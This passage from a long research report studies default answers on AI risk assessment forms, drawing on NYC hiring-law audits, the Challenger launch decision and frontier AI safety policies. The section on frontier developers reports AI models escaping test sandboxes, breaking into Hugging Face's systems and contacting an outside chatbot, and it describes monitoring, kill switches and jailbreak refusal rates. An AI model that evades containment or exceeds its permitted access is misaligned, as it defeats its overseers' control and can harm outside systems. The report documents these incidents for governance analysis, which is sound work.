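The interviews show what can happen, but not how often it happens. Several auditors who had published audits declined to take part, and those who took part had their own interests. Some also sold services to help clients improve their data and AI systems, so they might gain from describing those clients as unprepared.

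### A second look at enforcement

More audits have appeared since. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) analysed all 44 public audit reports they knew of by early November 2024. That is still few for a city with thousands of employers, but we can't tell how many there should be.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints.

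In the review, as in the repeat checks in Gujarat, a second body looked at the same companies. The violations it found were only potential, since an employer could still argue that the law did not cover its tool. According to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. The city had relied on complaints, which it was unlikely to get in such cases.

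*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The law remains in force, and *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) lists the same duties for employers as of June 2026. More inspections could uncover tools that employers haven't disclosed, but the vague definition will still leave room for argument about which tools the law covers.

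### The night before the Challenger launch

People can set aside a cautious written rule in a single conversation. On 27 January 1986, NASA was preparing to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning, and forecasters expected a night well below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, worried that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings in the rockets' joints, making them seal too slowly to hold back the hot gas.

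According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's engineers recommended in a conference call that evening that NASA delay the launch until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, rejected their reasoning, and his colleague George Hardy said he was appalled. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. During the break, a senior Thiokol manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then reversed the recommendation. A seal failed the next morning, and all seven crew members died.

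Contractors normally had to show before a launch that their equipment was ready, but that night the engineers felt they had to show that it wasn't. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, recalled a colleague's remark that it was up to them to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund similarly told the commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," which they were unable to do.

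Nobody could have met that standard, because the engineers had signs that cold made leaks more likely but no way to know that a particular seal would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the seals had held. A proof that they would all fail would therefore have been wrong, even though the launch was a disaster.

An AI assessor could face the same reversal even if the form doesn't change. Suppose the council's equality adviser rates unfair rejection as "possible" because the supplier hasn't released its test report. Under the written rule, the missing report is a reason to keep the bias test. But if a manager asks the adviser to prove that the tool is biased, it becomes a reason to lower the rating.

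NASA had formally restricted launches in July 1985 after earlier seal damage, but Mulloy had waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The senior officials in charge of the launch didn't know about the restriction or the waivers. The commission found that no system had required all levels of management to consider them.

### Was it only pressure?

The commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position "to accommodate a major customer". NASA was trying to reach 24 launches a year. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, some people believed Thiokol's managers were worried about their bid for a new booster contract. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly later blamed the managers' private discussion and called the way they made the decision unethical.

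Other witnesses remembered the evening differently. Hardy testified that he had refused to recommend a launch over Thiokol's objections. The senior Thiokol manager, Jerry Mason, said that NASA's comments had made little difference to him, and both he and Lund recalled a calm discussion of the engineering. Everyone involved, including the engineers, had a reputation to protect by then, so we can't be sure from their testimony what the managers were thinking.

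The evidence was also open to real dispute. Hot gas had leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause. Mulloy thought the engineers were inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful launches without it. He took the existing rules as the default and thought anyone who wanted to change them had to justify it. The engineers' default was not to fly in conditions colder than they had tested, so both sides could believe they were applying the normal burden of proof.

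The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that people at NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept seal damage as normal because flights kept returning safely despite it, and that managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The commission's evidence partly fits her account. NASA's booster staff had not classed the damage as an anomaly, so it never went through the usual system for reporting such problems to senior managers.

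Vaughan's explanation and the commission's can both be partly true. Years of accepting damage could make the managers sincerely believe that the launch was safe, while a customer's displeasure could make them more willing to act on that belief. The two explanations suggest different safeguards for AI self-assessment forms. If the main problem is a customer's influence on one decision, someone independent should approve that decision. If standards slip slowly, the approver may have become used to the same risk, so a reviewer also needs to see the number of earlier waivers.

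### Pressure on AI governance staff

Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that AI teams have strong incentives to call risks manageable. They add that people underestimate risks even without outside pressure, for instance because they are optimistic or stick too closely to the first estimate they hear.

Their argument draws on older research into accidents and human judgement, not on new data from AI staff. It gives good reason to expect low ratings, but it doesn't show how many assessors have had a manager ask them to change one. The New York interviews are closer to AI, but they mostly concern outside auditors and don't show what happens when an employee reports a high risk to the person who decides their promotion.

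Murphy and Matthews propose replacing broad guesses with 64 observable factors. A team would report whether anyone has tested for bias, how varied the affected people are and whether similar incidents have happened before, rather than estimate how likely a biased outcome is. A reviewer can check these answers more easily than a bare "unlikely". But a team under pressure could still choose which test to run, as the auditor's remark about selecting rows of data shows.

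### Hiding a risk, or failing to see it?

An assessor who gives a low rating that suits the firm may be deliberately hiding a known risk. Motivated reasoning may also have led the assessor to sincerely believe the more convenient interpretation of an unclear rule. Or the assessor may honestly disagree with others and would have given the same rating if no money were involved.

| Explanation | Possible example at the council | Evidence that would support it |
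|---|---|---|
| Deliberate suppression | The assessor has a test report showing bias and writes that none exists | Drafts, messages or measurements that contradict the finding |
| Motivated reading | The assessor decides that a quick skim is "meaningful" review because the launch is next week | The same person reads the same facts more strictly when the launch doesn't depend on the answer |
| Honest disagreement | Two assessors put the chance of harm at 18% and 22% | Differences in both directions that remain when nobody gains from either answer |

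In Gujarat, the pattern of pollution readings points to more than honest error. Careless measurements would have scattered on both sides of the true value, but the reported figures clustered just below the legal limit. Repeat checks found no such cluster in the true readings, which rules out the innocent explanation that plants controlled their pollution only as much as the law required.

Researchers could look for a similar pattern in the published results of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessments. An unusual number of scores just under the 50% boundary, above which a human must decide, would be a reason to look closer. Assessors might have chosen answers that lowered the score, or departments might have changed their projects to stay below the boundary. Someone independent would have to score the same projects again to tell which.

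Comparing the same auditors under both systems shows that the system changed what they reported, but the comparison alone can't show whether they knew their reports were false. In many cases they probably invented results deliberately, because the price of an audit was low and an auditor knows whether they took a measurement.

The New York evidence is much less clear. The 23 employers who said the law didn't apply could include some who were hiding a covered tool, some who had convinced themselves they were exempt and some who were right. An inspector could compare an employer's description of its hiring with its records. If recruiters almost never interviewed anyone the tool had ranked low, it would be hard to believe that the score was a minor factor. The records could show that the employer was wrong, but the inspector would need internal messages or earlier drafts to show that the employer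 knew it.

At Thiokol, the recommendation changed within half an hour without new measurements, which suggests that something besides the data influenced it. But Mason said that during the break the managers had discussed earlier tests in which badly damaged seals still held, so they may have honestly changed their minds after reconsidering old evidence.

To help reviewers investigate such a change, an AI self-assessment form could save each assessor's first rating, every later version, and who requested each change and why. Pressure is a more likely explanation if ratings mostly fall after a launch manager comments and no new test results arrive, while honest disagreement is more likely if ratings rise as often as they fall. A manager who knows about the record might pressure assessors privately before they enter a first rating, so reviewers would still need to reassess a random sample of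 systems themselves.

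## How do leading AI developers treat a danger they cannot rule out?

The companies that build the most capable AI models assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers, and whether it could act against its developer's instructions. Several publish a frontier safety policy, which sets out the rules they intend to follow. These policies began as voluntary promises, and the companies can rewrite them.

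### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A frontier safety policy starts with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that make a model too dangerous for ordinary protection. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology, for example, if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI tests new models for this ability and has to add safeguards if a model reaches the threshold, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, also lists conditions for halting development and an intention to test models in ways that don't underestimate their abilities.

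The tests are often inconclusive. Suppose a developer asks 20 novices to plan a laboratory procedure and gives ten of them the model's help. Six of those ten succeed, compared with four of the other ten. The gap is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −23 to +63 points. The developer hasn't shown that the model helps, but it can't rule out that the model helps a great deal. Under an exclusion default, it releases the model with its ordinary safeguards, while under an inclusion default it adds the stronger ones until better tests show that they are unnecessary.

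Anthropic explained in 2025 that its policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets requirements for models that "reach" a threshold, so someone has to decide how to treat a model that may have reached it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it releases a model at the "High" level, and at the next level, "Critical", it also needs safeguards during development.

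### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. All its earlier models had run under the weaker ASL-2. Anthropic had not determined whether the new model needed the stronger protections, but it could no longer clearly rule out that need, as it had for earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing the safeguards while its previous model was still below the threshold, because it expected a later model to reach it.

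The safeguards against misuse cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Separate AI programs check what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow range of harmful material. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. If, for example, the weights filled two terabytes and the limit was ten megabytes a second, a thief would need more than two days to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice.

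Anthropic reported that the filters needed moderate extra computing and warned that they would occasionally block legitimate questions. It reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. But it kept using the standard, including for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

Anthropic presented the decision as something its policy allowed, but the policy already required the safeguards if the company couldn't establish that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also dates a revision of the policy to 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. That revision narrowed the range of insiders against whom the ASL-3 security rules had to protect the weights, so the standard was easier to meet by the time Anthropic adopted it.

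A company that applies safeguards provisionally can also avoid other duties that depend on a definite finding. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, before it trained a model that reached ASL-3. The blog post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of abandoning that promise. A reader asked whether Anthropic had technically kept it, since the company had never found that Claude Opus 4 had definitely passed the ASL-3 threshold.

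### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as High while acknowledging in the *ChatGPT agent* system card, the safety document that accompanied the release, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm.

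Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the safeguards included refusing requests that might be meant to help produce a bioweapon and flagging suspicious ones for expert review. Another employee said releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible". Much of the burden presumably falls on students and scientists whose innocent questions look suspicious.

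OpenAI kept the precaution for later models. *GPT-5*, the system card for its next major model, used almost the same sentence about definitive evidence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) noted in a linked report that OpenAI still rated both of its new GPT-6.2 models High in biology and chemistry in November 2026. A definite answer is hard to get in this field because nobody can responsibly let novices try to make a real weapon.

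In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from deciding case by case to assuming in advance that new models could pose a high risk. It was planning on that assumption by December 2025, according to *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025). It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind handles this uncertainty by setting alert thresholds that a model should reach before it develops the dangerous capability itself. When a model reaches one, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, as the comparison *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* explains.

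The gap between the two marks works partly like an inclusion default, because Google has to respond before it has proof of danger. But an alert commits Google only to a plan, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 decision activated a standard the company had already written. The protection an alert gives therefore depends on what Google's own councils approve.

### Astra, and a doubt that lasted 25 days

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra the night before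 the announcement. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training.

OpenAI then tried to settle the question. Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a different test, it took control of a computer when the computer's browser opened a file Astra had prepared. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical.

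If OpenAI had waited for proof, Astra would have spent those 25 days under looser controls. The doubt ended quickly because a company can safely let a model attack the company's own copy of a browser.

The precautions had considerable drawbacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. A significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold in mid-August. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also slow or stop users' legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

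OpenAI said it slowed down because of both the doubts about Astra and an incident in July, when one of its research models got around the controls meant to keep it offline during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to make its training systems more secure.

The July incident also shows that an inclusion default, which is a rule for doubtful cases, does little about work that a company believes is safe enough. The framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. The model mainly responsible was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in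 which a model used tools.

### Are the safeguards good enough?

A developer can be as unsure about its safeguards as about its model, and the policies rely on the developer's judgement of whether the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

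The model still fails to refuse 8.5% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past the model at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI uses separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts. An outsider can therefore learn little from the refusal rate about how well the whole system works.

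Security claims are even harder for outsiders to check. After the release of ChatGPT agent, *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had the security controls its framework required, but added that a claim to have them would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". A company can therefore officially treat a model with caution and still decide for itself how much protection is enough.

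### What if a rival takes the risk?

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

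The exception is defensible under the threshold worked out earlier, because safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But it becomes a problem if several companies adopt it. If one of five developers dropped its safeguards, the other four could lower theirs to just above its level, and each could truthfully claim to be more careful than the worst. Outsiders would see the public acknowledgement, but OpenAI decides whether the overall risk has meaningfully increased.

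OpenAI made three announcements about Astra in August and September 2026, and tightened its safeguards in each. This is weak evidence about the clause, because OpenAI had just had a serious incident that it could not blame on a rival.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic made the largest change to a frontier safety policy in February 2026, with Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to hold back a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, even if it had to do so alone. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned improvements and Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026 after several smaller revisions,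 has appendices on commitments related to competitors and on the old safety levels.

Anthropic (2026) gave uncertainty as one of its reasons. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It also cited slow government action and said that safeguards for more capable models would be very hard to achieve without industry-wide coordination.

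Supporters can read this as a correction of rules that proved unworkable. The research organisation GovAI leaned towards this view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. But GovAI also worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still largely depend on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

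The other interpretation is that Anthropic retreated because stopping alone would have let its rivals overtake it. The uncertainty about biology doesn't justify a retreat, because an inclusion default is meant for ambiguous results like these, and in May 2025 Anthropic had responded to them by adding safeguards. Anthropic's point about coordination is stronger. A company can manage some filters and extra security when it is unsure, but an unsure answer does it far more harm if it can't put the safeguard in place and its only alternative is to stop.

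The text of the policy doesn't show which of the two readings is right, because competition is also the reason a company would lose so much if it stopped alone. The company's later conduct is better evidence.

### Six weeks in November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment (making models behave as intended) and security than the company had at the time.

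No incident prompted the delay, and no test had shown that the future model would be dangerous, since it did not exist yet. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph in which six weeks is described as "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to safety-related work.

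The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees the wait as a first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves.

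Anthropic did all this less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when investors might have preferred speed. This counts against the view that it gave up on caution once it loosened its policy. But management could also have chosen not to delay.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Amodei considers stopping or pausing the development of AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

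Amodei also believes that competition can make companies more careful. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence pushes others to race too, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate".

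### From a threshold to a permission

Under OpenAI's rules of 18 August 2026, if the company's monitors report that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to treat it as real and pause the work.

About a month later, a model in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. If the alarm was of the most serious kind, that was much longer than the rule allowed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

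OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes a system that depends less on a person's decision. If a model in the research stage reaches the internet, the software pauses the work automatically. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if the control system fails. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same fail-safe default for computer files.

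OpenAI also wants to put the burden of proof on the developer before training continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes structured safety documents for every frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally each document would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, of the kind already used in aviation and nuclear power. A threshold lets training continue unless a test shows a problem, whereas a safety case would stop training unless the developer can adequately justify continuing, so a question that nobody can answer counts against going ahead.

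OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they are not yet a strict condition. But since November, its models and their safeguards have had to pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and again before public release. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI said publicly that it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

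A safety case can be no stricter than the standard its reviewer applies. If a company reviews a safety case written by its own research team, the reviewer is in much the same position as the approving officer in an Australian agency, but with far more money at stake.

### Who outside the company can object?

Inside OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Outsiders mostly depend on an invitation from the developer. OpenAI has outside parties test its most capable models before release. After the Hugging Face incident, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations. Anthropic's current policy sets rules for external review of its Risk Reports, and the company has given embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.

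Reviewers can embarrass a company by finding and publishing evidence against its judgement, but they can't make it apply a safeguard. A frontier developer that chooses its reviewers and decides what they may see keeps much of the control that factories lost in the Gujarat experiment.

The law gives some outsiders more power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties the company's practices to California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act, so regulators can judge its conduct against published commitments. EconoTimes reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped from test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards. A court can overrule the company's view of which safeguards are enough, but this case began only after the escapes. Amodei has proposed that federal legislation require risk assessments,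 outside testing and embedded evaluators, which would give outsiders a right to inspect before anything goes wrong.

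## What does the evidence predict for AI risk assessments, and how could it be tested?

The research on pensions, surveys, hospitals, banks and factories supports five predictions about AI risk forms. The percentages below are rough judgements of how likely each is to hold in a typical organisation.

| Prediction | Main source fields | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| If staff have no stake in the result, they miss fewer obligations under an inclusion default than under an exclusion default | Pensions, organ donation, end-of-life care | High (85%) |
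| The default has less effect if the business wants to avoid the obligation | Bank overdrafts | High (80%) |
| If "not applicable" is easy to choose, some unsure answers end up there | Doctors' pay, vaccine exemptions | Medium (75%) |
| If a higher rating brings much more work, more ratings fall just below the threshold | Surveys, pollution audits | Medium (70%) |
| Assessors use an exit less if it needs a named approver and a public record | Vaccine exemptions, antibiotic prescribing | Medium for the approver (75%), low for the public record (55%) |

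### Reasons for the confidence levels

Defaults can change answers even on forms about grave matters. *Default options in advance directives influence how patients set goals*, a randomised trial, compared three versions of a form that records what care a patient wants near the end of life. When comfort care was the default, 77% of patients chose it, compared with 61% on a standard form and 43% when the default was treatment to extend life. The effect may be smaller on a risk form, because these patients were stating a preference, while an assessor is supposed to establish a fact.

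The direction of the effect is easier to predict than its size. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to forecast the average result of the nudge units' trials, the median guess was 4 percentage points, almost three times the actual 1.4. People who ran nudges for a living came closer, at 1.95.

Commercial pressure weakened the overdraft default, but banks had to persuade customers to abandon it. Nobody has measured how easily an employer can persuade its own assessors to abandon a default.

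When vaccination rules remove one exemption, some people switch to another. After California banned exemptions based on personal belief, medical exemptions more than tripled in about three years, as Devitt (2018) reports in *Study Examines Fallout of California Vaccine Exemption Law*. Washington State removed the personal-belief exemption for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in 2019, and religious exemptions rose, according to Public Health Post's *Blotchy Excuses*. The California ban still seems to have worked, since vaccination among children starting school came close to a record high. Similarly, a risk form that makes "no" harder to justify could have a net benefit even if some people switch to "not applicable".

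The prediction about extra work relies on research into filter questions, which surveys use to decide who gets follow-up questions. *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys* compared answers in a telephone survey with administrative records. When follow-up questions came straight after each filter, some people learned to answer "no" untruthfully to avoid them. Answers were more accurate when all the filters came first, although the problem did not always occur. The Australian form already collects its risk ratings before the longer sections, but an officer who has used it before knows what follows a medium rating.

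Evidence about approvers also comes from Washington State, where parents who wanted a vaccine exemption from 2011 needed a health care provider's signature confirming that the provider had discussed the benefits and risks with them. The exemption rate fell by 40%, or 2.9 percentage points, according to The Hospitalist's *Clarify medical exemptions to protect communities*. The law covered the whole state, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

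An experiment on antibiotic prescribing tested asking doctors for a written reason without requiring anyone's approval. When doctors ordered an antibiotic for an illness that did not call for one, an alert asked them to justify it. Their reason went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it, according to the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*. If they left the box empty, the record stated that no justification was given. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that inappropriate prescribing fell by 7 percentage points relative to the comparison group, although a smaller pilot had found no clear effect. Inappropriate prescribing rose again after the trial ended, according to ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic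 Prescribing* (2017), so an organisation would probably have to keep such a rule in place.

These doctors explained themselves to colleagues, not to the public. Publishing each opt-out might deter weak claims, but it might also lead firms to choose a way out that leaves no record, such as deciding that the law does not cover them.

Software may respond differently from people when it fills in the form. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 AI agents shop in a simulated grocery store, where the agents tended to keep preselected products. Longer reasoning weakened that effect on average but made the agents more responsive to information about what other shoppers chose. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) also tested defaults on AI agents, in a game where they chose baskets of prizes.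 An AI agent might therefore accept "decision support" on the council's form as readily as a hurried officer would.

Leaving doubtful answers blank for a person to complete could also lead to missed risks. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians assessed patients with help from an AI model. For one group, the model withheld its inaccurate predictions and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. This reduced the overall harm from bad predictions, but clinicians more often missed something they should have acted on (a false negative). Assessors might similarly take a blank as a sign that there is no risk.

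### How many obligations could a default save?

Suppose an organisation's assessors answer 1,000 questions about whether an obligation applies. They are unsure about 300, and 100 of those obligations do apply. Without a default, the assessors would keep half of the 300 in the assessment.

A rough estimate uses the 27-point average from Jachimowicz and colleagues and assumes that the shares of unsure items kept under the two defaults are equally far from 50%. An inclusion default then keeps 63.5% and an exclusion default keeps 36.5%. Of the 100 obligations that apply, the organisation misses about 37 with the inclusion default and about 63 with the exclusion default. If the defaults differ by only 1.4 points, the gap is between one and two obligations.

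Neither input comes from AI assessments. The 1.4-point figure is an average for light nudges, such as reminders and simpler letters, not for defaults. DellaVigna and Linos note that default changes tend to have larger effects. Using the figure here assumes that assessors would respond to a default as weakly as people usually respond to such nudges.

The table gives the averages before rounding. Its last row assumes that the inclusion default leads assessors to hide a fifth of their doubts by answering "no" or "not applicable".

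| Assumption | Missed, inclusion default | Missed, exclusion default | Unneeded, inclusion default | Unneeded, exclusion default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27-point difference | 36.5 | 63.5 | 127 | 73 |
| 1.4-point difference | 49.3 | 50.7 | 101.4 | 98.6 |
| 27-point difference, but a fifth of doubts hidden | 49.2 | 63.5 | 101.6 | 73 |

At the larger difference, the inclusion default adds 81 obligations, of which 27 apply. With the hypothetical figures for the council's bias test, the organisation would spend an extra £1.62 million to prevent £5.4 million of harm. At the smaller difference, it would spend an extra £84,000 to prevent £280,000. The harm prevented is 3.3 times the cost in both cases, because one in three of the unsure obligations applies. A stronger default therefore increases the total benefit without changing whether including the obligations is worthwhile.

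Hidden doubts matter much more when the default is weak. If the difference is 27 points, assessors would have to hide about 43% of their doubts to erase the inclusion default's advantage over the exclusion default. If the difference is 1.4 points, hiding 3% would be enough.

The calculation also leaves out confident mistakes. If assessors wrongly dropped an obligation in 5% of the 700 answers they felt sure about, they would miss another 35 obligations under either default. The inclusion default would then reduce the total number of missed obligations by 27%, compared with 43% if we count only the unsure answers.

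### The closest existing experiments

No published trial seems to have compared inclusion and exclusion defaults on an AI risk form or any similar compliance form. Hanif and colleagues came close by testing a decision tree, but the tree had no default for doubtful answers.

Other experiments on AI assessment varied the help people received. *VERA* (2026) used bank staff to test a dashboard for applying the EU's AI Act. Its designers aimed for at least 12 participants and compared how many of six questions each person got right in each condition. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) ran 15 workshops with different brainstorming methods, some with AI help, and had experts rate the risks and benefits people came up with. *RiskRAG* (2025) gave people two styles of risk report in random order and had them write an email based on what they read.

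These studies show that researchers can run controlled experiments on AI risk assessment, at least on a small scale. None shows what happens to an obligation when the assessor doesn't know the answer.

### Designing the missing trial

A trial could give every assessor the same case files and randomly assign each assessor one of four forms:

- On the inclusion form, "unsure" keeps the obligation.
- On the exclusion form, "unsure" leaves it out.
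- On the forced-choice form, the assessor has to answer "yes" or "no".
- On the referral form, "unsure" sends the question to a named expert.

It is hard to guess how forced choice would compare with the two defaults. In the organ donation experiment that White and colleagues describe, forced choice gave almost the same result as the default to donate. In the trial of advance directives, the result for the standard form was near the middle between those for the two defaults.

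The referral form needs a rule for questions that the expert hasn't answered by the deadline, or it will have a hidden default. The researchers should also record how often people use referral, since only six of the 67 users in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues opened the expert's contact details.

The researchers should decide in advance which questions are doubtful, for instance by removing the supplier's test report from the file, and then count every answer to those questions. Comparing only the people who tick "unsure" on each form would be a mistake, because the forced-choice form has no such box and an inclusion default may discourage people from ticking one.

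An expert panel would work from the complete files, without knowing which form produced which answers. The researchers would take the panel's answers as correct and count the missed and unneeded obligations on each form.

The panel could be wrong too. Its members may disagree, as the four raters in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* did about some requirements of the EU Act. Even if they agree, people with similar backgrounds may make the same mistake, so a mixed panel of lawyers, engineers and people who know the affected groups would be safer. If the panel splits over a vague term such as "meaningful", the researchers should report that question separately rather than treat one answer as correct.

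The assessors could work on past or invented projects, so that nobody loses a real protection because a project was randomly assigned an exclusion default. But assessors may take less care when their answers have no real consequences. A later trial could use live projects, with the organisation applying the panel's decision regardless of the form's result.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives advice that also applies to this trial. Researchers should keep the layout identical across groups, log what participants do, and decide how they will judge quality before they see the results. They should also check whether participants are using AI tools, because otherwise the trial might measure how a chatbot responds to the default.

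### How many answers would it take?

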